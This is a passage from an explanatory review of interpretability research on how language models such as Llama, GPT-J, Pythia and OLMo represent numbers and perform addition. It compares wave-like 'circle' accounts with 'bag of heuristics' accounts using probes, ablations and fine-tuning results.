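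The three Llama models belong to one family, but Meta did not train them independently. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing parts of the network, and then training what was left to match the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. The rise from 34.3% to 99.8% could therefore reflect how much of the larger model's number structure survived this process, rather than what a model of each size would learn if trained independently. Naganna and colleagues' finding that shared neurons follow more consistent rules in larger Llama models has the same weakness.

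DeepSeek-V3 is not only larger than the other models but also newer, and it was trained on different text. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Its vectors are also longer, which gives a linear probe more directions to work with. The researchers write that these remainders become readable in larger or newer models. The table has no models between 8 and 671 billion parameters, so we can't tell at what size remainders after division by 7 would become readable, or whether size is the reason.

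The advantage of larger models disappears for numbers that span several tokens. The researchers took numbers up to 999,999 and probed the last token's vector in the middle of seven of the models, leaving out DeepSeek-V3:

| Model | mod 7 | mod 10 | mod 100 | mod 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | –1.2 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | –1.8 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | –0.1 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 |
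| Llama 3.2 3B | –0.2 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | –0.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | –0.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |

GPT-2 does better here than Llama 3 8B, which is more than 60 times its size. Tokenization may explain part of this. The Llama models split 123456 into "123" and "456", so the last token determines the remainder after division by 10, 100 or 1,000. The remainder after division by 7 also depends on the "123", and it isn't readable in any model in the table.

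### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what makes remainders readable, the researchers trained their own models with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In one set of experiments they kept the design of the transformer fixed and removed particular kinds of information from its training. The scores for the last digit were:

| Change to the training | Kappa for mod 10 |
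|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| The model sees at most 8 numbers at once | 77.2 |
| It sees 64 tokens at once instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| It sees at most 2 numbers at once | 53.0 |
| It sees 8 tokens at once | 51.7 |
| It sees only 1 number at once | 45.0 |
| It sees 2 tokens at once | 40.6 |
| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 28.8 |
| Random numbers replace the originals, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |

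The peaks barely changed in any of these experiments, but the readable remainders depended on context, both the words around a number and the other numbers nearby. Either kind of context alone gave the model some information about last digits. A model given only one number at a time scored 45.0%, and one whose numbers had lost their connection to the surrounding words scored 28.8%. When random replacement destroyed both kinds of context, the remainders were no longer readable.

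The network's design also matters. Two recent alternatives to the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, also learned readable remainders from this text, but the LSTM did not. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, had a smaller effect. Changing it from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score from 72.1% to 85.4% and Gated DeltaNet's from 69.7% to 77.8%, but lowered Mamba-2's from 80.1% to 76.7%.

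These models are all roughly the same size. Even the best of them is well below the 99.9% of GPT-2, which has less than half as many parameters, so other aspects of training can outweigh size.

The researchers also tested whether readable remainders help a model learn to add. They trained both the normal transformer and the one previously trained on random numbers on sums of 6-digit and 9-digit numbers, and the normal one learned much faster. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that pretrained number embeddings help a small GPT-2 to add. But random replacement also prevents a model from learning anything else about numbers from their context, such as their size, so the remainders may not fully explain the difference.

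### Long and short sums

A network can also learn readable remainders without any ordinary text, depending on which sums it is trained on. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, with two optimizers and two random starting points for each. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly readable in every run. When both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, the accuracy of reading these remainders stayed near chance.

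The difference comes from tokenization. Each token holds up to three digits, so a 9-digit number takes three tokens, and the network has to add the groups separately:

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \gamma_i) \bmod 1000$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are matching groups of digits, $\gamma_i$ is the carry from the group to the right (0 or 1), and $c_i$ is the group that the network writes. For 12,347 + 5,815, the last groups add up to 1,162, so the network must write 162 and carry 1. Computing $c_i$ is therefore addition modulo 1,000, like the sums modulo 113 that small transformers solve with circles. Any representation that captures remainders after division by 1,000 must also capture remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, because these numbers divide 1,000.

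A sum below 1,000 never wraps round, so nothing in the task favours those remainders. Networks trained on these sums with Muon developed peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. Of two networks trained with AdamW from different starting points, one grokked and the other never generalised. Remainders were unreadable even in the network that generalised, so a network can apparently learn to add single-token numbers without them. The GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained without pretraining also lacked short periods.

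Number length and tokenization both differ between these experiments, so the researchers also trained networks with two tokenizers on the same 6-digit sums. The network that read three digits per token learned the peaks and the readable remainders, while the one that read most 6-digit numbers as single tokens learned neither. This is good evidence that the tokenizer matters, at least for networks that train only on sums. Pretrained models, however, learn readable last digits from text even for numbers that are single tokens.

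The periods changed with the number base. In base 15, the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 were readable, but in base 16 none were. The researchers suggest that a network can't split the problem into smaller independent ones in base 16, because 16 isn't a product of smaller numbers with no common factor, as 10 is of 2 and 5. This can't be the whole explanation, because the small transformers learned to add modulo 113 with circles, and 113 is prime, so it can't be split this way either.

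### Reading the exact number

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could identify an exact number, not just its last digit, from its embedding. They used models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have a single token for every number from 0 to 999. Their probe assumes that the embedding is a combination of waves, and they tested it only on numbers it had not seen in training. It was nearly perfect on almost every model and more accurate than probes that assumed a straight line or binary digits. It got nothing right when the researchers shuffled the embeddings, so its accuracy wasn't just a result of being flexible enough to fit anything.

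The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings show little sign of the wave pattern, and the probe did badly on them. But it adds better than any of the smaller OLMo 2 models:

| | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in addition | 22.21% | 1.12% | 0.21% | 0.05% |

This is the clearest sign so far that a model can add very well without wave-like number embeddings. But OLMo 2 32B could still use circles to add, because Kadlčík and colleagues examined only its embeddings, and its first layers could build circles from them.

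Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this work and called wave-like representations "almost perfectly universal". They compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families and found that all share the same 63 strongest waves. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which agreement was perfect, which makes the figure less impressive, but ordinary word pieces agreed much less. They left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, which excludes OLMo 2 32B, the known exception.

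Their evidence from inside the models is stronger. They collected the vectors for numbers in recipes, medical codes, legal documents and mathematical problems, and trained a new probe on each layer of six models. The probe learns the period, strength and starting point of each wave. In most layers, it identified more than 90% of the numbers it had not seen in training. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others too, so the models keep the same representation through most of their layers. For numbers longer than one token in Llama 3.2 1B, a probe could also identify the preceding group of digits from the last token's vector with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens.

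### Representations and mistakes

If imprecise representations cause wrong answers, mistakes should be more common with numbers that the probes misread. In the OLMo 2 models up to 13B, 21% to 41% of addition mistakes involved at least one misread number, compared with 1% to 8% in the Llama models. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common misread numbers are across all the sums. If a probe misread a tenth of the numbers, about 19% of all pairs would include at least one, so about 19% of mistakes would involve a misread number even if misreading and mistakes were unrelated.

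Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted the embeddings of the only four numbers their probe misread in Llama 3.2 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999) to fit the pattern of the others. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. This is direct evidence that the pattern affects answers, though for only four numbers.

Štefánik and colleagues probed Llama 3.2 3B for the answer rather than the inputs. Their probes recovered the correct result more often when the model went on to answer correctly. But for 26.3% of the multiplications the model got wrong, a probe on at least one layer recovered the right answer. The model may have computed the result in these cases and then lost it, although testing every layer gives the probes many chances to be right by luck.

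They then pushed the vectors towards the wave pattern for the right answer, which corrected up to 30% of mistakes in multiplication and 42% in division. The researchers had to know the right answer in advance, as with Du and colleagues' changes to individual neurons. They also chose the strength of the push that worked best for each layer. The experiment shows that later layers respond to the wave pattern, but not that a weak pattern caused the mistakes.

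### Readable features a model may not use

A model may not use everything a probe can read. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found an example when they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The model's number vectors lie along a curve, but it compares numbers mainly by their position along a single straight direction. Swapping only the part of the vector along that direction was enough to change the model's choice. Addition could still rely on the curve, since circles are less useful for a task that depends on order, such as comparison.

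Kumar and colleagues measured how common this gap between readable quantities and quantities that affect the answer is in arithmetic. They looked at 108 quantities, such as carries and answer digits, at the equals sign in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The quantity was readable in 89% of all combinations of model, layer and quantity. Where they could identify the shape of its representation and test it, removing that shape clearly affected the answer in only about 42% of cases.

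Many shapes also seem to belong to a related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit may be detecting the 21 instead. By the researchers' criteria, 81% of the shapes came from related quantities. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all the tests, a count they consider conservative because the tests are strict.

Nobody has run comparable tests on the remainders that set DeepSeek-V3 apart. These remainders could help with addition by separating numbers that GPT-J's four circles cannot, such as 82 and 182, which leave different remainders after division by 3 (1 and 2) and by 7 (5 and 0). In Llama 3 8B the remainder after division by 3 can be read almost perfectly, yet none of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B has a period of 3. To test whether larger models use these remainders, researchers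 would have to remove them from the number vectors and see whether addition gets worse.

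## How the mechanism changes as one model learns

Comparing saved versions of a single model avoids most of the differences in training text and design that complicate comparisons between models.

### Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 onwards

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that trained Pythia-6.9B, published copies of the model from many points in its training. Nikankin and colleagues examined the final copy, from step 143,000, and earlier ones at intervals of 10,000 steps, back to step 23,000. That was the earliest copy in which they found good arithmetic, although even the finished model gets most of the addition and subtraction problems they tested wrong.

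Some of the neurons that followed a rule at the end of training, such as "the result ends in 8", already followed the same rule at early checkpoints. The share that did so rose gradually over training.

The mechanism could have changed despite the gradual rise, because the model might at first have relied on other rule neurons that it later stopped using. Nikankin and colleagues therefore measured the circuit's faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all the neurons that followed a rule at that time and once with only those that kept the same rule to the end. The neurons that kept their rule accounted for 79% of the rule neurons' contribution on average. The rest came from neurons that later lost their rule or changed to another.

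The third test looked for a mechanism that doesn't use rule neurons. At each checkpoint, the researchers took 50 problems per operation that the model answered correctly, and removed neurons whose rules fit each problem. Removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, while removing random rule neurons lowered it much less. A model with an independent way to answer, such as a table of memorised sums, should still have got some of the problems right.

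This is good evidence against a separate backup route, at least for the problems that Pythia gets right. It is weaker evidence about how the rule neurons work together, because a Clock that ran through the same neurons would fail in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in the fully trained Pythia. Looking for the helix at the same checkpoints would show whether the circles and the rule neurons develop together.

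The bigger limitation is that the analysis starts at step 23,000, 16% of the way through training, when the model can already do some arithmetic. The model could have memorised small sums and then switched to rules before that point. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the rules emerge steadily and do not replace another mechanism, but their evidence supports this only for the last 84% of training. Earlier checkpoints of Pythia are available, but the ablation test would be hard to run on them because it needs problems that the model answers correctly.

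Nikankin and colleagues also suggest that models may settle on simple rules early and then keep reinforcing them, which could prevent the models from learning something better. They did not test this.

### Why there is no sudden switch

*Convergent Evolution* provides some evidence about the earliest part of training by tracking the number embeddings of a much smaller model, a 300-million-parameter transformer, from the start of its training on text. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 grew smoothly, as did the accuracy of probes for the matching remainders. These results cover only how the model represents numbers, since a model of this size and training is too weak for a proper test of its mathematics.

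The small networks that add modulo 113 instead memorised their training sums first and lost the memorised answers much later. The main reason is probably repetition. Those networks trained on the same sums thousands of times, so memorising them reduced the error quickly. A language model trains on a stream of new text, in which most three-digit sums are rare. A memorised answer to 226 – 68 would seldom be useful again, while a rule about last digits would help with many other problems.

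The networks that *Convergent Evolution* trained only on addition fit this explanation. There are about 500,000 sums in which both numbers and the result are below 1,000, and training went through them roughly 1,000 times. In the one run that grokked, the network learned its training sums first, and its accuracy on unseen sums jumped only after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. With numbers of up to nine digits, there are too many possible sums for most to repeat, and accuracy rose smoothly without a period of pure memorisation. Repetition may not be the only cause, because the longer numbers also take several tokens, which changes the task. But Nanda and colleagues saw the same contrast in five-digit addition when they changed only the supply of examples.

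Averaging could also make Pythia's development look smoother than it was. The measurements combine thousands of neurons, many rules and four operations, and the checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart. If each rule appeared suddenly but at a different time, the total would still rise gradually.

The Clock also formed gradually, so the difference is that training removed an earlier mechanism from the small networks. Nobody has found such an earlier mechanism in Pythia.

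### Teaching Llama 3.1 8B to count further ahead

Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers choose what the model learns between the two measurements. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model answers this one by adding 6 and 4 and converting the total to a month. They used all 1,074 questions with totals up to 96. Before fine-tuning, Llama correctly answered every question with a total up to 12, but only 36.3% of the full set.

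The researchers tried two training methods. Both left the original parameters unchanged and trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights, in the MLP of one early layer. Both used only the 210 questions with totals up to 24.

The first method was ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusted the adapter to make the correct month more likely. The second adjusted the adapter to move the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 at layer 18, without using the correct month. For the problem "four months after June", the ideal positions on the circle with period 10 are 216° for June and 144° for the offset.

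With the best settings for each method, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 71.9% and training on the circles raised it to 73.3%. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the settings by their accuracy on totals from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

The two methods differ more in how far the improvement extends. This table compares them with adapters of the same size in the same layer:

| Total | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on circles |
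|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 24 (used in training) | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25 to 48 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 66.9% |
| 49 to 96 | 27.4% | 30.7% | 67.9% |
| All | 36.3% | 54.3% | 73.3% |

Training on answers often helped only with totals up to 12 beyond the training range, even when the researchers extended that range. Training on circles helped with much larger totals. The table shows results for the settings that worked best for circles, but training on circles also gave better results for totals above 36 in 73 of 85 pairs of matched settings.

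Llama's training on circles included no totals above 24 and no answers, but afterwards the model could often convert totals such as 61 to the right month. It probably already had some ability to do this, but could not use it reliably because its representation of the numbers was too imprecise.

### Sharper circles

To see what had changed inside the model, Todd and colleagues measured how closely its vectors at layer 18 fit ideal circles for the total. For periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, the fit ($R^2$) rose by 0.23 on average, while for other periods it rose by only about 0.04. Both methods had this effect, although the second had trained only the circles for the month and the offset, not those for the total. A dial with 12 positions would suit the task better than circles based on tens, but the model did not develop a clear one at this layer. The training seems to have refined the mechanism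 that Llama already had, which makes this a likely case of extension. (At layer 22, some circles with other periods, such as 14, 25 and 33, also became clearer, and it is not obvious why.)

Controls show that the positions on the circles matter. When the researchers shuffled which number belonged at which position, training reduced accuracy to 10.2%. When they used random planes instead of the circles' planes, accuracy fell to 28.4%.

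But the circles don't explain the whole improvement. Training the model to place the month and the offset at evenly spaced points along straight lines raised accuracy to 60.5%, a gain about two-thirds as large as the one from circles. Training only the circle with period 2 gave 63.0%. That circle indicates only whether a number is odd or even, which can't identify a month, so the training must also have improved something it did not target.

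Todd and colleagues looked for this by copying parts of the fine-tuned models' vectors at layer 18 into the original model. Copying the sharpened circles for the month and the offset raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than copying random directions did. They then copied the 16 directions along which the original and fine-tuned vectors differed most. This raised accuracy to 65.5% with vectors from the model trained on answers and 68.9% with vectors from the model trained on circles, which was most of the gain from fine-tuning.

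Those 16 directions mainly carry the total. When the researchers replaced the values along these directions with an average over all questions with the same total, accuracy was still 62.9% and 60.5% for the two models. When they averaged over questions with the same offset instead, accuracy was only 38.5% and 22.2%.

Todd and colleagues conclude that the training has useful effects beyond the circles it targets. But the first swap might have failed for a simpler reason. Llama does much of the addition in the MLP at layer 18, so the separate circles for the month and the offset may no longer matter by the end of that layer. The swap left out the circles for the total, so it does not test whether sharpening those improves the answers.

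Ordinary fine-tuning worked well when the adapter was in an early layer but hardly helped when it was after about layer 14. This surprised the researchers, because Feucht and colleagues had suggested that the model makes some of its mistakes after the addition, when it converts the total to a month. Changing an early layer could still correct these mistakes if the conversion needs a more precise total than the model usually computes.

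Removing the 28 addition neurons from the fine-tuned models would test extension more directly. The new accuracy should fall sharply if it depends on the old mechanism.

### New connections or a new mechanism

Other researchers have interpreted fine-tuning on arithmetic as creating a new circuit. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose problems that models initially do badly on. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on addition and subtraction, separately for several ranges of numbers:

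| Numbers up to | Before | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.9% | 96.8% |
| 300 | 18.3% | 79.2% |
| 500 | 9.9% | 63.6% |

At several points during fine-tuning, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components affects the answer, and kept the top 5% as the circuit. The circuit's components stayed largely the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much. Most of that change was in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed. Connections also changed more than components in two other open models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

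Wang and colleagues then used this finding to improve the training by giving larger adapters to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Pythia reached 82.7% on numbers up to 300, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the larger adapters. This suggests that the layers they identified are important for learning the task. But it does not show that the mechanism is new, because refining an existing mechanism would also require changing the layers that carry it out.

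Another limitation is that they scored each connection by comparing a problem with a version that has a different operation, such as 61 + 45 and 61 – 45. A connection that carries only the number 61 has the same signal in both versions, so its score is close to zero. The circuits may therefore leave out much of how the numbers reach the last token, and some of the changes may be in how the model tells addition from subtraction.

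A complete list of changed connections would still be weak evidence of a new mechanism, because different sets of connections can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The main task was to continue a sequence by copying an earlier token, and the circuits were extracted using groups of common or rare tokens. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of tokens also produced different connections.

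Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to use two separate rules, one for copying and one for recalling memorised pairs. The circuits for these rules differed in function as well as structure. The same approach could help show whether fine-tuning strengthened the old mechanism in Pythia-1.4B or replaced it. If the connections from before fine-tuning still produce most of the correct answers in the fine-tuned model, the training probably strengthened the old mechanism. If only the new connections do, replacement becomes much more likely.

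## What the models share and where they differ

Researchers have studied addition in models that differ in almost every respect, as the main cases show:

| Model | MLP | Tokens per number | Numbers added | Accuracy | Reported mechanism | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformers | Simple | One | 0 to 112, modulo 113 | Nearly 100% | Clock or a close relative | Fitted formulas, ablation |
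| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned (1.5B) | Simple | One | Up to 260 | 99.7% | Long waves for size, short waves for remainders | Filtering out waves |
| GPT-J (6B) | Simple | One | 0 to 99; 0 to 300 | 80.5%; 23% | Helix and Clock; rule neurons | Patching, ablation |
| Pythia-6.9B | Simple | One | 0 to 99; 0 to 300 | 77.2%; 30% | Helix and Clock; rule neurons | Patching, ablation |
| Llama 3 8B | Gated | One | 0 to 300 | 97% | Rule neurons | Patching, ablation |
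| Llama 3.1 8B | Gated | One | 1 to 100 | 95% | 28 neurons that add on six circles | Swapping subspaces, ablation |
| Qwen3-4B and 8B, Gemma-3-4B | Gated | One per digit | Three numbers of 10 or 12 digits | Not comparable | Continuous estimate of the carry | Pushing vectors, probes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Simple | One | Up to 99; up to 520 | 97%; 79% | Attention copies numbers, MLPs combine them | Intermediate predictions, swaps |
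| Llama 3 70B | Gated | One | 0 to 300 | 97% | Rule neurons | Patching, ablation |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Not public | 0 to 99 | 100% | Rough size and last digit on separate paths | Transcoder, changes to features |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | Gated | One | None | Not tested | Unknown, but remainders are readable | Probes only |

The most detailed account is of GPT-J, one of the worst of these models at addition, while researchers have probed the largest model only for how it represents numbers. In most accounts, attention brings the numbers together at the last token, later MLPs do most of the remaining computation, and the model handles the rough size of the answer at least partly separately from its last digit.

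### One neuron, two descriptions

A neuron that fires when the result leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 fits both main accounts. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a modulo rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave with period 5 that peaks at 2, 7, 12 and so on. *Modular Arithmetic* describes a neuron in layer 21 of Llama 3 8B that fires when the result ends in 6. A neuron tuned to a circle with period 10 might do the same.

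Nikankin and colleagues published four randomly chosen addition neurons from Llama 3 8B, along with the ten numbers that each one supports most. All four have a plausible description in terms of waves:

| Neuron | Rules it matches | Numbers it supports most | Possible description as waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, 10226 | Either number is below 100 | No clear pattern | A long wave, or position on a line |
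| Layer 17, 1463 | Either number is 2 more than a multiple of 5 | Nine of the ten end in 2 | A wave with period 5 in each number |
| Layer 31, 2919 | The result has 6 in the tens place, or ends in 64 | All ten end in 63 or 64 | A peak that repeats every 100 |
| Layer 31, 9208 | The result is between 240 and 270, or has 5 in the tens place | 250 to 259 | Rough size plus a wave with period 100 |

Neuron 2919 favours 63, 163, 263 and other numbers at about the same point in each hundred, as a wave with period 100 would. Its label suggests that it detects a digit, but a detector for 6 in the tens place would support 60 and 69 as much as 63.

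Smooth waves can also produce sharp rules. Suppose a neuron adds three waves of amplitude 1, with periods 2, 5 and 10, that all peak at numbers ending in 8. The total is 3 for those numbers and at most 0.5 for all others. If the neuron fires only when the total exceeds 1, it follows the rule "ends in 8". Researchers could therefore describe the same neuron in terms of a rule or waves, depending on whether they look at when it fires or at its input.

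Finding neurons that fit the Fourier account is not evidence against the heuristic account, or vice versa. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter, but they consider the ones Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL "only a partial view", because other features and many heuristics that rely on these features also contribute.

### Rules that do not fit the circles

Range rules are the hardest to explain using the circles that researchers have found. Neuron 9208 supports 254 more than 154, but these two numbers share a position on every circle whose period divides 100. The neuron must also depend on other information about size, such as a wave with a longer period or the helix's straight line. Rules about the hundreds digit are hard to explain for the same reason.

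A rule about the tens digit fits better, but it requires great precision. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 64.5 has a value of 0.960 at 60 and 69, and 0.941 at 59 and 70. A neuron that fires above 0.95 would detect a 6 in the tens place, but a small error in the wave would make it wrong near 60 and 69. Extra circles, such as those with periods of 20 and 50 in Llama 3.1 8B, could sharpen the boundary.

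Some of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues tested use remainders after division by 3, 7, 11 or 13, which match none of the six periods that Feucht and colleagues found. One subtraction neuron matches the rule "the result is a multiple of 8", but the ten numbers it supports most are 96, 192, 224, 288, 336, 384, 576, 608, 672 and 768. All of these are also multiples of 16, and several are familiar from computing. A wave with period 8 would support 8 and 104 just as strongly, so this neuron may instead have learned a set of common numbers.

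The rule that both numbers are identical depends on their difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for neurons has terms for each number and for their sum, but none for their difference, so it can't describe such a neuron well. In subtraction this hardly matters, because the rule is the same as "the result is 0". In addition, the rule seems to be very rare. Naganna and colleagues counted the rule families that Llama 3 8B's shared neurons matched on sums written in symbols, with these results:

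| Kind of rule | Number of matches |
|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the result | 808 |
| Remainder of the result | 596 |
| Range of the result | 387 |
| Digit pattern in an input number | 222 |
| Range of one or both input numbers | 230 |
| Remainder of one or both input numbers | 39 |
| Exact value of the result | 22 |
| Identical input numbers | 0 |

More than half of these matches are for digit patterns in the result or its remainders, the rules that most resemble waves. But the count doesn't separate division by 5 from division by 7, so it can't be used to determine how many remainder rules correspond to a known circle.

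### Independent votes or a structured sum

The two accounts still disagree about how neurons work together. If the neurons are a bag of heuristics, each one helps when its rule fits the problem, and the rest are irrelevant. If they add on circles, neurons that favour wrong answers can also help. Suppose that two neurons write to the circle with period 5, and the result should leave a remainder of 2. With invented numbers, their support for each remainder might be:

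| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron pointing at 1 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | –0.81 | –0.81 |
| Neuron pointing at 3 | –0.81 | –0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Total | –0.50 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | –0.50 |

Neither neuron supports 2 most strongly on its own, but their combined support is strongest for 2. The procedure that matches neurons to rules would probably assign one neuron to remainder 1 and the other to remainder 3, so both would seem irrelevant to this problem.

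The best evidence for a structured sum is that the outputs of the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B add up to arrows that point close to the correct positions. There would be no reason for independent rules to be arranged this way. Nikankin and colleagues also found a hint of such a sum. When they removed the neurons for one rule, accuracy on additions that did *not* fit the rule also fell, to 86% on average. But many neurons match several rules, which could explain the drop just as well.

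A more direct test would be to keep only the neurons whose rules fit a problem and set the others to their average values. The model should still answer correctly if the others are irrelevant, but its accuracy should fall if they contribute to a structured sum, especially for results that no single neuron identifies on its own.

Defenders of the bag-of-heuristics account can reply that the 28 neurons are all in one layer and do not produce the final answer. Llama still gets about a quarter of sums right without them, and something else must supply the size of the total. Even in GPT-J, the late neurons support answers in patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark found too complicated for simple sines and cosines. The circles also describe GPT-J's multiplication and division less well than its addition, and Nikankin and colleagues set out to explain all four operations.

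Both accounts could be right about different layers. The middle layers might add the numbers on circles, and the late layers might use something closer to a bag of heuristics to turn the total into a token. The four neurons above fit this, since the two in layers 16 and 17 respond to the input numbers and the two in layer 31 support particular results, but four neurons are far too few to establish it.

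Both accounts are also flexible enough to be hard to refute. Nikankin and colleagues based their list of rules on neurons they inspected, and they suggest that the neurons without a recognisable pattern might implement heuristics too. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods, and that models of different sizes may learn different methods.

### Unfamiliar numbers

A model's arithmetic errors are weak evidence about whether it uses a general method or a collection of rules, because either could produce them. In principle, a general method should work on pairs of numbers the model has never seen, while a collection of rules may have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues contrast Llama 3 8B's mistakes with the robustness of a genuine algorithm. But GPT-J gets almost a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute its errors to an imprecise method.

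A bag of heuristics could also cover every case. Ten rules for the last digit and 100 rules for ranges of ten numbers (0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on) would be enough to identify every result from 0 to 999, so a model with these 110 rules could add any pair whose sum is in that range, as long as each neuron fired exactly when its rule applied. A table would have to cover roughly 500,000 pairs to do the same.

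The accounts differ more clearly about results outside the familiar range. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 does not help produce 1,165, while a wave with period 10 still gives the right last digit. The Llama 3 models complicate this comparison because they split numbers above 999 into several tokens, which changes the task. GPT-J has a similar complication at 100, where its number vectors change abruptly. Even if it adds two-digit numbers by rotation, it may need a different version of the helix for three-digit numbers.

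The fine-tuning experiments by Todd and colleagues offer some support for circles here, since sharpening the circles helped Llama 3.1 8B with totals far beyond those used in training. But the task also required the model to convert the total to a month.

OLMo 2 would be a good model for a more direct test because the Allen Institute for AI has published the model's training data. Researchers could count how often each sum occurs in the data and compare the model's accuracy on common and rare sums of similar size. If the model uses a general method, its accuracy should differ only slightly between the two.

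### Why GPT-J scores 80.5% in one study and 23% in another

GPT-J's accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it:

| | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the problem | "Output ONLY a number." | None |
| Numbers | 0 to 99 | 0 to 300 |
| Addition | 80.5% | 23% |
| Subtraction | 89.6% (subtracting 23 only) | 9% |

Larger numbers alone could explain the gap in addition. Only about 11% of the sums that Nikankin and colleagues used have both numbers below 100. If GPT-J had solved 80.5% of those, it would have needed to solve about 16% of the rest to reach 23% overall.

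But the prompt's wording must matter too, since Kantamneni and Tegmark got much worse results when they gave the models only the sum. Even with the instruction, nearly half of GPT-J's wrong answers were not numbers. Neither study changed the prompt and the range separately, so we can't say how much of the gap is due to each.

Baeumel and colleagues did hold the prompt fixed, in a different model, GPT-NeoX-20B. They asked it questions such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". It got 97% right when the numbers and their sum were below 100, and 79% when they went up to 520.

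Llama's accuracy depends much less on the test than GPT-J's. Llama 3 8B got 97% of bare sums up to 300 right, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of two-digit sums right with a helpful prompt. Llama's lead over GPT-J is 74 percentage points on the first test but only 17.5 on the second. Much of the larger lead may come from recognising the task and handling larger numbers, neither of which requires a different way of adding two-digit numbers such as 37 and 45.

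### Similar size, different accuracy

GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain most of the difference between them. They differ much more in the amount of training data. EleutherAI trained Pythia on 300 billion tokens (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*). GPT-J's training used about 400 billion. Meta says it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, about 50 times as many as Pythia, so Llama has had many more opportunities to learn from sums, prices, dates and tables.

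The amount of text is only one possible cause, because Meta also used different text, a different tokenizer and gated MLPs. Gating lets neurons multiply directly, but a model can add well without it. After fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 99.7% of sums with numbers up to 260, though it has ungated MLPs and only 1.5 billion parameters.

That result also shows that a model with 1.5 billion parameters is large enough to add numbers of this size. The released GPT-2 XL almost always fails at such sums because of what it learned in training, not because it is too small. A larger model may still learn addition more easily from ordinary text, where it has to learn much else at the same time.

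*Convergent Evolution* provides the best controlled evidence that factors other than size matter. It compared models of equal size and found that their number embeddings varied with the training text, design and optimizer. The paper did not trace how those models add, so it remains unclear which of the differences between Pythia and Llama changes the mechanism.

### A strong model and a weak one

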